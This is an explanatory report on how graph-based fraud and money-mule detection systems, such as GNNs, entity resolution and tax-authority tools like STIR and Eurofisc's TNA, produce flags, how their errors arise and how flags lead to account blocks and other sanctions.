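# Errors in graph-based fraud and anomaly detection used for enforcement

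## What a fraud flag is and how it leads to a sanction

Graph-based fraud detection uses the connections between people, accounts or firms to pick out which ones to investigate. Banks, tax offices, benefit agencies and police forces use it. A graph is a set of nodes (people, accounts, firms) and the edges that join them (payments, shared addresses, family ties). Connections matter because criminals usually split stolen money and move it through several accounts, and each transfer on its own can look like rent or a salary. The accounts in the middle often belong to money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal funds. According to Ahmad and Deodhar's *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026), a study of Indian bank accounts, some mules take a cut, many answered a job advertisement or did someone a favour, and a few never find out what went through their account.

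Such a system produces a flag, a signal that a person or account deserves attention. A flag is not a finding of fraud, but it can lead to a frozen account, a stopped benefit, a tax penalty or a criminal investigation. Some of these steps come before anyone has established that fraud took place.

### Six accounts

In an invented example, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva and Finn each hold one account at the same bank. The six accounts are the nodes of a graph, and six edges join them.

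| Edge | Type | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada → Ben | payment, €3,000 | A caller posing as the bank tricked Ada |
| Ben → Cleo | payment, €2,000 | Cleo sold Ben a scooter |
| Ben → Dan | payment, €1,000 | Dan is a second mule |
| Cleo → Finn | payment, €500 | Rent |
| Eva → Finn | payment, €500 | Rent |
| Cleo – Eva | shared address | Flatmates |

The bank's computers receive only the first two columns. Cleo and Dan therefore have almost the same position in the graph. Each received money from Ben within hours of the fraud, and nothing in the bank's records shows which of them sold a scooter and which is a mule. Ada reports the fraud the next morning, and the bank has to decide what to do about the accounts Ben paid.

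Real graphs have more kinds of node. Ahmad and Deodhar built theirs from retail-banking records that the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an arm of India's central bank, released. They made a node from every row of seven tables, which listed accounts, customers, branches, addresses, postal codes, counterparties and 237.8 million transactions. Each payment node has one edge to the account and another to the counterparty, and two accounts at the same address are two steps apart.

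### Four uses of a graph

"Graph-based" covers four rather different activities, and they go wrong in different ways.

Tracing follows money from account to account and marks each account it reaches. The result becomes ambiguous when stolen money mixes with other money. Suppose Ben already had €1,000 of wages in his account when Ada's €3,000 arrived, and that he paid Cleo before he paid Dan. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) describes three rules that researchers have applied to stolen bitcoin, and each gives a different result for Cleo. Under the "poison" rule, any stolen input taints everything that leaves the account, so all of her €2,000 counts as stolen. The "haircut" rule taints payments in proportion to the stolen share of the balance. Three quarters of Ben's balance was stolen, so €1,500 of Cleo's money counts as stolen. Under "first in, first out", the oldest money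 leaves first, so Cleo receives Ben's wages plus €1,000 of Ada's money. If Ben had paid Dan first, this rule would taint all of Cleo's payment and none of Dan's.

The choice of rule also determines how far a mark spreads. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) applied the poison and haircut rules to a couple of large bitcoin thefts from 2014 and found that by 2017 more than 90% of active wallets carried some taint. Such a mark doesn't show what the account holder knew.

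Entity resolution means deciding which records in different databases belong to the same person or firm. It usually comes first because it determines the nodes of the graph. During this step, each record is a node, and each edge has a score for how closely two records agree on details such as name and date of birth. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which keeps every edge above a fixed cut-off and treats each connected group of records as one person. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three are treated as one person, however little A and C have in common. The paper's tests used synthetic records and South African HIV laboratory data, not fraud cases, but a bank or benefit office that links its files this way runs the same risk of merging different people. If Cleo's record is joined to that of a convicted namesake,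 the namesake's conviction is on her file before any model computes a fraud score.

A third way to use the graph is to turn it into extra columns in a table. For each account, an analyst computes network features, such as how many counterparties it has, how densely those counterparties deal with one another, or how often the account lies on the shortest path between two others. An ordinary model, often a collection of decision trees, then scores each account using these features and the account's own data. This approach is common. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 papers and found that about half relied on features that experts had defined by hand.

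Graph neural networks (GNNs) don't need the hand-made columns. A GNN scores a node by combining the node's own data with data passed along edges from its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks for Financial Fraud Detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes each round of this process in two steps. The model first gathers the neighbours' data into one message, then uses that message to update the node. If data can travel along edges in both directions, then after two rounds Cleo's score depends partly on Ada and Dan, with whom she has never dealt.

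Many fraud flags don't involve a graph. A single bank often cannot see the full network of payments because much of it runs through other banks. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), by Yuge Zhang and colleagues, gives this as the reason for detecting money mules from ordinary customer tables rather than from a graph.

### Learning from past cases, or looking for the unusual

In supervised detection, a model learns which patterns went with which labels in past cases. Each label is the case's recorded outcome, such as "confirmed mule". Ben's account might score high because earlier mules also received a large sum and forwarded most of it the same day.

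Anomaly detection needs no labels because it looks for whatever departs from the normal pattern. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes one common technique, which trains a model to reconstruct the graph and flags the parts it reconstructs badly. In the example, the oddest account could well be Finn's. If he lets twenty flats, he receives twenty similar payments on the first of every month, which hardly anyone else does.

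Methods that need no labels are appealing because, as Deprez and colleagues point out, institutions can investigate only a small part of their transactions, so labels are few, and launderers change tactics, so old cases become less useful as a guide. But these methods look for rare patterns, and rarity is a poor indicator of crime. *A Label-Free Heterophily-Guided Approach for Unsupervised Graph Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that researchers have tuned and tested many anomaly detectors on data with artificial anomalies added, and that these detectors can do worse than random scoring on fraud data. Supervised detection instead finds more of what investigators found before, including their mistakes.

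### From score to flag, and the mistakes on the way

Either kind of model usually gives each account a number. Someone then chooses a threshold, and every account above it gets a flag. Ahmad and Deodhar trained a supervised GNN to score each account from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.640, the value that best balanced missed mules against false alarms on a separate batch of accounts. They then applied this threshold to 14,110 accounts that the model had not trained on. To keep the test fair, they gave the model each mule's history only up to the day before the bank's investigation concluded.

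| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mules | 337 | 36 | 373 |
| Other accounts | 68 | 13,669 | 13,737 |
| Total | 405 | 13,705 | 14,110 |

Four measures come out of this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that really are fraudulent: 373 of 14,110, or 2.6%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are fraudulent: 337 of 405, or 83%.
- Recall is the share of fraudulent cases that the system flags: 337 of 373, or 90%.
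- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags: 68 of 13,737, or 0.5%.

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. The 68 wrongly flagged accounts make up 0.5% of innocent accounts but 17% of flagged accounts, and the 17% is what matters to an analyst reviewing a flag. The gap widens as fraud gets rarer. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is close to useless here because a model that never flagged anybody would score 97.4%. Deprez and colleagues nonetheless found papers that reported only accuracy.

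The 13,737 other accounts are called innocent because they have no confirmed label, but some may belong to mules whom no one investigated.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but can increase the other by much more. Ahmad and Deodhar also counted the results when analysts review the 500 highest-scoring accounts, which included 340 mules and 160 other accounts. Compared with the 405 flags above, the 95 additional alerts added about three mules and more than 90 people without any confirmed wrongdoing.

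The same study gives a first indication of what the graph adds by comparing the GNN with three tree-based models that received each account's own history but no information about its neighbours. One of these, XGBoost, put 99 mules among its first hundred alerts, against 92 for the GNN. Further down the list the tree-based models fell behind, and at their own thresholds the best of them found 222 of the 373 mules. On this dataset, the graph gave no advantage to a bank that could review only a hundred cases, but it helped a great deal in finding most of the mules.

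### Anomaly, suspicion, finding

The rest of this report distinguishes anomalies, suspicions and findings. An anomaly is something unusual, like Finn's twenty rents. A suspicion is a reason to check, such as Cleo receiving money from an account that a fraud victim has reported. A finding is a conclusion that someone has established on evidence, for instance that Dan knew what he was doing. No score, however high, is a finding, because a score measures resemblance to past cases or distance from the normal.

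Dutch law builds part of this distinction into its reporting system. Banks, payment firms, casinos and others report "unusual" transactions to FIU-the Netherlands, the national financial intelligence unit. According to its *2025 Annual review* (2026), the unit received 3,055,362 such reports in 2025. About 60% of them met a fixed criterion, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, and required no suspicion. In the same year the unit declared 92,043 transactions "suspicious" and passed them to police and other services in 15,068 case files. Investigators then decide, by their own priorities, what to pursue. Some cases end in a conviction. In June 2025, for example, the Amsterdam District Court convicted a man of embezzling €414,147 in healthcare funds after the unit had spotted large transfers from a care company to his private accounts.

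The figure of 92,043 out of three million is not a 3% hit rate, because about half of the reported transactions had no direct link to the Netherlands, and four in five case files concerned people whom investigators already considered suspects. Nor do the figures measure how well graph methods work, since fixed rules and the judgement of bank staff also generate reports. They do illustrate how much sorting lies between "unusual" and "suspicious". *EU AML framework alert reporting obligation shifting from unusual to suspicious transactions* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Projective Group, says that new EU rules will move some of that work to the banks from 2027, when they will have to judge whether a transaction is suspicious before reporting it.

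UK public bodies have a similar rule. The National Fraud Initiative compares payroll, benefit and other records across councils, health trusts and pension schemes. This is record matching, which is related to entity resolution but doesn't score networks. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* (2026) tells participating bodies not to assume that a match shows fraud or error until a person has investigated it. Some matches turn out to reveal underpayments.

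### The human check and the sanction

Cleo's flag now goes into an analyst's queue. According to *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026), banks must know who their customers are, monitor transactions, suspend accounts they consider suspicious and report promptly to the authorities. The bank may therefore block Cleo's account on suspicion alone, before asking about the scooter. The corresponding measure for a benefit claimant is a stopped payment, and for a taxpayer it may be an audit or a penalty.

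The check consists mostly of questions that cannot be answered from the graph. British banks that belong to Cifas, a fraud-prevention body with a shared database, can record a marker against a customer who has misused an account. The marker stays for a set period and usually makes it hard for the customer to get new financial products. *DRN 6130608*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision about a Revolut customer, explains that Cifas accepts that criminals dupe some people into becoming mules, and that its guidance requires members to speak to the customer to find out whether they acted knowingly.

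The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276164*, a 2026 decision about a Mr O and TSB Bank, shows how this works in practice. After receiving fraud reports about money paid into Mr O's account, TSB blocked the account and asked him to explain the activity, but he did not reply. TSB recorded a Cifas marker on 13 February 2023, and the account closed in early April. Mr O complained in July 2025, saying he had lost his card and believed a housemate had used the account. The ombudsman was not persuaded, because Mr O's story had changed, he could produce no messages or details to support it, and the money had moved on quickly to another account.

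The decision mentions fraud reports and device records but no graph model, so it bears only on what happens after a flag. TSB needed more than suspicion, but it did not have to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. It needed reasonable grounds to believe that a fraud had occurred, and evidence "clear, relevant and rigorous" enough for a confident report to the police. Mr O's silence in 2023 also counted against him. Cleo has a much better case if she still has the advertisement for the scooter and answers the bank's message in time.

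## Where graph methods are used in enforcement

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) was linking financial records into networks by March 1993. Its Artificial Intelligence System processed reports that American banks must file, nearly all of them about cash deposits above $10,000. *Technologies for Detecting Money Laundering*, a chapter of a 1995 study for the US Congress, describes how the system first grouped reports with similar names, addresses or social security numbers and treated each group as one "subject", an early form of entity resolution. Rules adapted from a customs service system then gave every transaction, subject and account a suspiciousness score. Analysts chose whom to pursue partly based on these scores, then drew the network around each choice with link-analysis software.

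Analysts needed the links because a single cash report contains very little information. A $12,000 deposit could come from a restaurant or a drug dealer, and only the surrounding accounts and businesses might help an analyst tell them apart. According to the chapter, link analysis "does not automatically construct meaning from those links", so an analyst had to decide whether a network was a set of ordinary business ties or a criminal organisation.

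By May 1995 the system had led to more than 400 reports for investigators, covering over $1 billion in possibly laundered funds. FinCEN had also received just over a hundred feedback forms from other agencies, more than 90% of which mentioned a new case or relevance to an existing one. That percentage does not measure the system's precision, because many reports had probably drawn no feedback, relevance to an investigation is not a finding of guilt, and the forms did not cover people whom analysts had examined and dropped.

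Most of the figures that operators of later systems have published are also amounts of data, sums of money or numbers of detections. The operators differ in how much they disclose about their methods.

| System | Run by | Nodes and edges | What is public about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Network Analytics Platform | UK Cabinet Office | People, organisations and places, with links such as shared addresses | Record linking; no learned graph model disclosed |
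| Quantexa contract | HMRC, the UK tax authority | Not disclosed | Joins up data; analytical method not disclosed |
| ANGIE | Australian Taxation Office | Entities and their relationships | Graph database and network analysis |
| ARANEUM | Polish tax administration | Taxpayers and other points of interest, and relations between them | Network analysis; data not disclosed |
| Transaction Network Analysis | Eurofisc, the EU's VAT fraud network | Businesses and their cross-border sales | Automated analysis; details not disclosed |
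| GOTCHA! | Researchers, for Belgian social security | Companies and the resources they share | Learned model with network features |
| COVID-19 compensation checks | Danish Business Authority | Not disclosed | Graph analysis combined with machine learning |
| MuleHunter.AI | India's central bank's innovation hub, for banks | Not disclosed | Machine learning; use of a graph not disclosed |
| STIR | Polish clearing house and tax administration | Firms, accounts, linked people and payments | Secret; connections are one criterion |

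None of these operators is publicly known to run a graph neural network. The nearest case is Belgium. According to IOTA, an association of European tax administrations, a Belgian official gave a talk on "exploring the potential" of such networks for detecting tax fraud. Banks have published measured results for graph models, but those results are little evidence of how accurate the public systems in the table are.

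### Networks built from linked records

The closest descendants of FinCEN's system combine entity resolution with a network view for investigators. In January 2023 the UK's Public Sector Fraud Authority, which helps departments tackle fraud against the state, hired the software company Quantexa. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists the purchase as a "Single Network Analytics Platform" for government and the banking sector. It gives an end date of 2 January 2026 and a maximum value of £3.46 million over four years if the government uses every extension.

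The UK government's *Cutting edge data and AI tech to help government hunt down fraudsters* put the price at £4 million and described an earlier project in which Quantexa helped the Cabinet Office look for fraud in the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which gave businesses government-backed loans during the pandemic. They analysed an initial 250 networks of people, organisations and places, and processed more than 100 million data items. The announcement doesn't give the number of networks that contained fraud or the number of borrowers who were wrongly suspected. It mentions a target of £180 million in fraud savings, but that covered all of the authority's work in its first year.

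A talk by John Harms, Quantexa's head of government solutions, describes how a network becomes a case. According to Kimbell's (2026) summary in *Counter Fraud Investigation*, the software starts with entity resolution, then shows which accounts, phones and addresses each person shares with others. The result feeds into an investigation, an automated sorting of cases or a referral. Harms argued that fraudsters reuse the same phones, bank accounts and addresses. This is true, but couples and flatmates also share addresses, so the edge between Cleo and Eva in the six-account example would look the same as one between two fraudsters.

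Harms also said that a five-week pilot had achieved what investigators had been trying to do by hand for five years. This is a vendor's claim about one investigation of seized dark web servers, and it doesn't measure how many links were wrong. Julie Barnes, chief investigator at the UK's Insolvency Service, said at the same event that investigators who search data with an AI tool today must be able to repeat the search in court two years later with the same parameters and logic.

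In May 2026 Quantexa (2026) announced a ten-year, £175 million agreement with HMRC, worth about fifty times the earlier Cabinet Office contract. The company says the programme will give the tax authority a connected view of its data and help it identify "tax at risk". It also presents its platform as a basis for "augmented and automated decision-making", without specifying which decisions HMRC would automate, if any. The announcement includes no accuracy figure. The agreement also covers data infrastructure and customer service, so the announcement doesn't establish that HMRC will use a network score to choose taxpayers for audit.

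Other tax offices have built similar tools. In December 2020, a local partner of the graph database company TigerGraph won a $1.6 million contract with the Australian Taxation Office. According to iTnews' *ATO embeds TigerGraph graph database to fight tax avoidance*, the database was to be part of ANGIE, a tool for the office's tax avoidance taskforce, and to store entities as nodes and their relationships as edges. Poland's ARANEUM similarly connects taxpayers with lines that measure the relations between them. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* lists it among machine-learning functions, but says the Polish authorities don't specify the data it uses.

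In an account of a 2021 seminar, IOTA (2021) mentions using graph tools to find missing traders in VAT fraud and to help with debt collection. The same connection in a graph can therefore have different consequences. It might help one official find a company's new address and lead another to open a fraud inquiry.

### Following goods through a chain of companies

The EU's Transaction Network Analysis resembles tracing, but it follows the cross-border sales that companies report for VAT instead of payments.

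The fraud it targets relies on sellers not charging VAT on goods sold to a business in another EU country. The buyer resells the goods at home, collects VAT from its customer and disappears without paying it to the tax office. Other companies, called buffers, may then resell the goods to make the trail harder to follow, until a final company exports them and reclaims VAT. If the goods return to the first country, the cycle can start again, which is why the scheme is called a "carousel". Witczak and Valihura (2026) point out in *The Assessment of the Bank Account Blockade by the Use of STIR* that some companies take part unknowingly. A buffer that knows about the fraud and one that doesn't can occupy the same place in the chain, as Cleo and Dan did.

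According to VATupdate's *EU Transaction Network Analysis (TNA) fights VAT fraud* (2021), Belgium and its Benelux partners started a TNA pilot in 2014, and ten countries had joined by 2016. Most member states have voluntarily used the full tool since May 2019. Officials in Eurofisc, the network of national VAT fraud experts, use it to collect data from several databases and automatically identify suspicious transactions. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Council Regulation (EU) No 904/2010* (2025) describes this analysis as "based on Eurofisc input", a phrase that does not specify whether experts write the rules or a model learns from past cases.

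The software doesn't impose a penalty. Once Eurofisc has identified potential fraudsters, national tax offices start their own checks. They can cancel a company's VAT number to make further trading difficult, and they refer the most serious cases to prosecutors.

The Commission's main evidence of the tool's success is the value of suspicious transactions found. It reports that Eurofisc's group on carousel fraud found €4.7 billion in 2017 and €1.5 billion in 2018, before the tool was introduced, and €14.6 billion in 2023. But the evaluation's yearly table gives €12.7 billion for that group in 2023, and the larger figure appears to include €1.9 billion from a separate group on vehicle fraud. In 2020, the first full year with the tool, the carousel group found €3.3 billion, less than in 2017.

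| Year | Suspicious transactions found by the carousel group |
|---|---|
| 2017 (before the tool) | €4.7 billion |
| 2018 (before the tool) | €1.5 billion |
| 2020 | €3.3 billion |
| 2021 | €8.1 billion |
| 2022 | €10.9 billion |
| 2023 | €12.7 billion |

The rise since 2020 is still large, and the national officials the Commission surveyed were very positive about the tool. But trade in goods between member states also grew by 37% between 2018 and 2023, and the sums include transactions that were only suspicious and measure the value of the trade rather than the tax lost. The Commission says nobody can draw a direct link between these cooperation tools and the VAT collected.

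Calculating precision would require a record of what national tax offices found when they followed up each signal. Eurofisc's annual reports might contain one, but member states have kept them confidential. Countries have sometimes given very little feedback on signals. In 2018, some countries sent their partners 480 signals about online sales and received one response. Those signals came from a new working group and concerned a different type of fraud, and the Commission says feedback has since improved.

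Most of the member states that answered the Commission's consultation want to add more data, including the owners and managers of fraudulent companies, rights over their bank accounts, and information from anti-money-laundering authorities. This could help officials find the organisers behind a chain of shell companies. It would also connect the companies to many more people, some of whom might have had only a minor or past role.

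### Models that learn from the network

GOTCHA! is the best-documented learned system in the table. Véronique Van Vlasselaer, Tina Eliassi-Rad, Leman Akoglu, Monique Snoeck and Bart Baesens developed it to detect social security fraud in which a company deliberately goes bankrupt to avoid paying its contributions. The people behind the company may then start another with much the same resources.

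*GOTCHA! Network-Based Fraud Detection for Social Security Fraud* uses a graph that connects companies through the resources they share, with edge weights that depend on time. An algorithm spreads suspicion scores from known frauds through the network, so that companies without a label receive a score from their surroundings. A classifier then uses these scores as network features, together with each company's own characteristics.

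*Guilt-by-Constellation*, a companion paper by Van Vlasselaer, Akoglu and colleagues, extends the reasoning to groups. It examines how the riskiness of a group of connected companies can predict the future label of a new member. A new company may therefore look risky before it has done much, which is useful if fraudsters set it up to replace a bankrupt one but less fair to an honest business that took over the same premises.

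*Fraud Analytics Using Social Networks*, in Database Trends and Applications, reports that GOTCHA! reached an accuracy of up to 98%. This figure comes from the developers' own analysis, and accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for the mule accounts. The article's more useful claim is that network information was highly significant for the results. This supports using the graph, but an inspector can't tell from it how likely a particular flag is to be right. A score also can't prove intent, which is what separates this fraud from an ordinary bankruptcy.

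The Danish Business Authority combined graph analysis with machine learning in checks on COVID-19 compensation, according to an advertisement from the graph database company Neo4j for a talk by the authority's Marius Hartmann. The advertisement describes some of these uses as already in production. Its description could fit a model that uses network features, a graph neural network, or two separate tools whose results an official compares. Because it is a vendor's webinar invitation, it is evidence that the system existed but not that it worked well.

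### MuleHunter.AI

India has one of the largest deployments of mule detection, but public descriptions of it do not make clear what role graphs play. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub built the system, MuleHunter.AI. Outlook Business' *RBI Introduces AI to Curb Financial Frauds* reported that Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the central bank, invited banks to help improve it. About 26 of 53 banks had reportedly adopted it by 9 February 2026, according to the law firm AMLEGALS' summary of information the Supreme Court of India recorded that day.

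The hub (RBIH) says that its model analyses transaction and account data and is faster and more accurate than the fixed rules banks used before, which produced many false positives. It gives no figures for either system. George (2026), writing in the Malayalam newspaper *Mathrubhumi* in September, described a tool that also tracks IP addresses, devices and false identity documents, and sends alerts in real time. Devices and IP addresses could be nodes in a graph that connects accounts with the same user, but they could equally be columns in an ordinary table, such as "number of devices in the past week".

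Ahmad and Deodhar used data released by the same hub, but they tested their own model on a particular set of accounts. Their results don't establish that MuleHunter.AI uses a graph or that it makes the same number of mistakes.

The most striking public number comes from EaseMoney, a financial website, which cites a newspaper report that the next governor, Sanjay Malhotra, spoke of 20,000 mule accounts detected every month and "a good success rate". It is unclear from the report whether banks had confirmed all of these accounts as mules or whether some were only alerts. If all 20,000 were alerts and one in six was wrong, roughly the share in Ahmad and Deodhar's test, more than 3,000 account holders a month would be wrongly flagged. This is an illustration, not an estimate of MuleHunter.AI's error rate.

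A flag can lead a bank to examine the customer, restrict the account or report suspicious transactions to India's financial intelligence unit. The data behind the flags is also growing. In May 2026 the hub agreed to exchange intelligence on mule accounts with I4C, the government's cybercrime coordination centre, including identifiers from I4C's registry of suspects. A bank can then receive an alert about a customer it has never had a problem with because another agency suspects them.

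### STIR: a secret score with public statistics

Unlike GOTCHA!, Poland's STIR uses a secret algorithm, but the authorities publish a good deal about what happens to the companies they act against.

The system monitors business accounts for signs of tax fraud, especially VAT fraud. Banks send their data to the National Clearing House, an interbank payment company owned by private banks and the central bank. The clearing house gives each business a risk indicator and passes it to the tax administration, along with daily lists of transactions. According to the Polish government, by the end of 2019 the system covered 3.95 million businesses, 5.47 million people connected to them and about 11.5 billion transactions. It had placed 58,000 businesses in groups with an elevated risk.

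When a journalist for AlgorithmWatch's *Pre-crime at the tax office* (2020) asked how the indicator works, the clearing house replied that the law protected this information. The criteria in the 2017 law include sudden, unusual account movements and transfers to countries with a high risk of fraud. According to Witczak and Valihura, the risk analysis also considers connections, but the public record doesn't show whether it does so with a learned graph model, a few rules about known associates or something else. The University of Antwerp classifies STIR as a machine-learning system for scoring taxpayers and lists the network tool ARANEUM separately.

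The tax administration adds its own data and decides whether to act. If the information indicates that a company may be using its bank for tax fraud, and a block is necessary to prevent this, the administration can order the bank to block the account for 72 hours. It can extend the block by up to three months if it has good reason to fear that the company won't pay a tax debt of more than €10,000. Between 2022 and 2025 the authorities extended 1,126 of the 1,135 blocks they ordered.

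Blocks are much rarer than flags. The Polish Ministry of Finance's *Odpowiedź na interpelację* (2026), a written answer to a member of parliament, reports 129,982 businesses with an elevated risk in 2025 and 131,536 in the first half of 2026. A second answer from the ministry on the same date shows that blocks affected 293 businesses in 2025, or about one in 440 of those flagged. The human stage evidently filters out many flags. The ministry also says that STIR data can never be the only basis for concluding that companies belong to a carousel, because officials must compare it with tax returns and invoice files.

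AlgorithmWatch describes a complaint to Poland's human rights commissioner from the owner of a blocked company who couldn't pay his employees. The law allowed exceptions for wages, but the procedure was long and cumbersome.

In another answer, from May 2026, the Polish Ministry of Finance said that in six cases between 2022 and 2025 it had blocked a company and the risk of tax fraud was ultimately not confirmed. That would be about 0.5% of blocks. The ministry added that these cases had revealed other risks, including money laundering. The count depends on the administration's own final view of each company, and other bodies disagreed with its decisions more often.

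| Outcome, 2022–2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocks | 1,135 |
| Complaints to the tax administration against extensions | 364 |
| First-instance decisions changed after a complaint | 14 |
| Complaints to regional administrative courts | 177 |
| Court rulings against the authorities | 34 |
| Cases in which the ministry accepts that tax-fraud risk was not confirmed | 6 |

The courts ruled against the authorities about once for every five complaints, although some rulings concerned complaints from earlier years. (The yearly figures in the May answer add up to 27 rulings, but its text and the breakdown published in July both give 34.) The number of innocent companies could be lower or higher than the number of rulings. After 2021, for instance, the courts held that a block is lawful only if the company is currently using its bank for tax fraud, so a company could win because its suspected fraud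 was in the past. Most blocked companies never went to court, but this doesn't prove that the authorities were right, because a business that had lost access to its money might not have been able to afford a lawsuit.

Witczak and Valihura conclude from the small number of blocks and successful challenges that the tax administration does not abuse the power. They also examined seven Supreme Administrative Court judgments from 2022 to 2024, all of which upheld the authorities. This small sample is incomplete, since the ministry reports a successful appeal to that court in 2023. They also cite an earlier analysis of lower-court rulings that traced bad blocks to officials' ignorance of how certain businesses operate and to minor differences between invoices and payments. A company that pays its suppliers in instalments could produce such a difference without doing anything wrong.

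These outcomes all concern companies that an official had already chosen from a much longer list. In 2025 about 129,700 businesses had an elevated risk score and no block. When the member of parliament asked what share of flagged businesses the tax administration went on to analyse or audit, the ministry gave no number and replied that its offices use the scores in their current analyses, together with other tax data.

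## How other people's records change a person's score

Poland's clearing house keeps its scoring formula secret, and few operators publish theirs. But the basic arithmetic of a graph neural network is public, and it shows how a person's score can rise because of what somebody else did.

Such a model gathers data from an account's neighbours and updates the account in rounds, a process that researchers call message passing. If it simply averages the neighbours' data, one round (or "layer") is:

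new value = σ(a × own value + b × average of the neighbours' values + c)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights a, b and c to make the results fit the labels of past cases as closely as possible. In a real model, each value is a list of numbers and each weight is a table of numbers, but the steps are the same.

### A worked score

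Suppose that training has produced this formula:

score = sigmoid(2 × own feature + 4 × flagged share of neighbours − 3)

The own feature could be the share of incoming money that leaves the account within a day. For one customer it is 0.2.

| Flagged neighbours | Sum inside the sigmoid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 + 0 − 3 = −2.6 | 0.07 |
| One in four | 0.4 + 1 − 3 = −1.6 | 0.17 |
| One in two | 0.4 + 2 − 3 = −0.6 | 0.35 |

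The customer's conduct is the same in all three rows. With a threshold of 0.3, only the last row produces a flag, so the customer could be flagged simply because the bank had looked into two of their contacts. Another customer who passes on every euro within a day but has no flagged neighbours would score 0.27 and stay below the threshold.

These weights are invented, and a real model may give neighbours much less influence and may not use their flags. Most graph neural networks pass along the neighbours' ordinary data, such as amounts and account age, so a contact can raise someone's score just by having a record that resembles a money mule's.

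With several rounds, the output of each becomes the input of the next:

value after round k = σ(aₖ × own value after round k−1 + bₖ × average of the neighbours' values after round k−1 + cₖ)

Losavio, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) explain in *SALT-GNN* that after k rounds, a node's value contains information from up to k steps away. In the scooter example, suppose that the bank has flagged Ben, that the other five accounts each have an own feature of 0.2, and that data can travel both ways along an edge. Cleo has three neighbours, one of them flagged, and scores 0.22. Eva has no flagged neighbour and scores 0.07. The second round uses the same formula, with the average of the neighbours' first scores in place of the flagged share. Eva now scores 0.12, but she would have scored 0.09 if the bank had never flagged Ben, even though she has never dealt with him and it was her flatmate who sold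 him a scooter.

Models differ mainly in how they average neighbours' data, and the review by Deprez and colleagues gives the formulas for the common types. A graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two accounts' numbers of connections, so a neighbour with thousands of connections counts for less. GraphSAGE samples a fixed number of neighbours at random and keeps the account's own data separate from theirs. A graph attention network (GAT) learns which neighbours to give more weight.

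### Homophily

Neighbours are informative because connected people tend to be alike, which is called homophily. Baesens (2015) describes fraud as a social phenomenon in which fraudsters often work with other fraudsters. If ten accounts belong to one ring and each looks only slightly odd, averaging them makes the common signal clearer. In Ahmad and Deodhar's Indian test, the graph model found far more of the mules than the models that didn't use neighbours.

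The usual measure is the homophily ratio, the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label. It can mislead when fraud is rare. In the scooter example, where Ben and Dan are the mules, four of the six edges join accounts of the same kind, but two of Ben's three neighbours are innocent. If 100 of a graph's 10,000 edges joined fraudsters to honest people and the rest joined honest people to each other, the ratio would be 99%, even though every fraudster's neighbours were all honest.

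Fraudsters have good reasons to deal with honest people, since they need victims and ordinary payments make an account look normal. Averaging then does harm because smoothing mixes nodes "that should be kept apart", as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* puts it. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, reports that this blurs boundaries and leads to more missed fakes. Some of the fraudster's data also ends up in the honest neighbour's score.

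Honest people with few connections seem to be the most exposed. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning*, counted the neighbours of honest users in three public fraud datasets and found that fraudsters were mostly next to honest users with few connections. Well-connected users had many more honest neighbours, who diluted the signal from any fraudster. The datasets did not cover bank payments, but averaging works the same way there. In the worked example, one flagged contact out of two raises the score to 0.35, while one out of two hundred leaves it at 0.07. A newly arrived student with two payees is therefore at more risk from one bad contact than someone with a long banking history.

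Some models address this by removing edges that look unreliable or treating links between unlike accounts differently. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering* (2026) adds a second graph that joins nodes with similar data, whether or not they have dealt with each other, and reports good results on four financial datasets. The second graph should help find fraudsters who hide among honest customers, but it also means that a person's "neighbours" can be strangers who bank in a similar way.

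### Landlords, employers and shared addresses

Some nodes connect people who have nothing else in common. An employer pays hundreds of staff, a landlord like Finn collects rent from twenty flats, and a hostel may be the registered address of forty people. If the bank links all the hostel's residents to each other and a quarter of them have flags, a resident whose own feature is 0.2 scores 0.17 instead of 0.07. This is one way mistakes can fall more heavily on some groups.

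Such hubs also put all accounts within a few steps of each other. After a few rounds of averaging, the accounts can become almost indistinguishable, a problem called over-smoothing. Deprez and colleagues suspect that it affected their own tests. On a graph of real bitcoin transactions, where two nodes were on average 16 steps apart, most graph neural networks did better than a model that used only each transaction's own data. On simulated bank payments from IBM, where the average distance was under four steps, all the networks did worse than that model, one of them only slightly. On the bitcoin data, the model without neighbours scored 0.59 and the GAT 0.68, measured roughly as precision averaged over all possible thresholds. On the IBM data, they scored 0.019 and 0.008. Over-smoothing may not be the whole explanation, because laundering made up only 0.27% of the IBM payments and training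 was unstable.

Losavio and colleagues sorted test results by how many payments the receiving account had received and found that an overall score can hide complete failure on the busiest accounts. The table shows results for 32,000 simulated accounts, 5% of them suspicious. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

| Model | F1, all accounts | F1, accounts with 2,000 or more incoming payments |
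|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.785 | 0.000 |
| PNA (several statistics) | 0.852 | 0.178 |
| TransConv (attention) | 0.827 | 0.442 |
| GAT (attention) | 0.821 | 0.573 |
| SALT-Trans | 0.855 | 0.733 |
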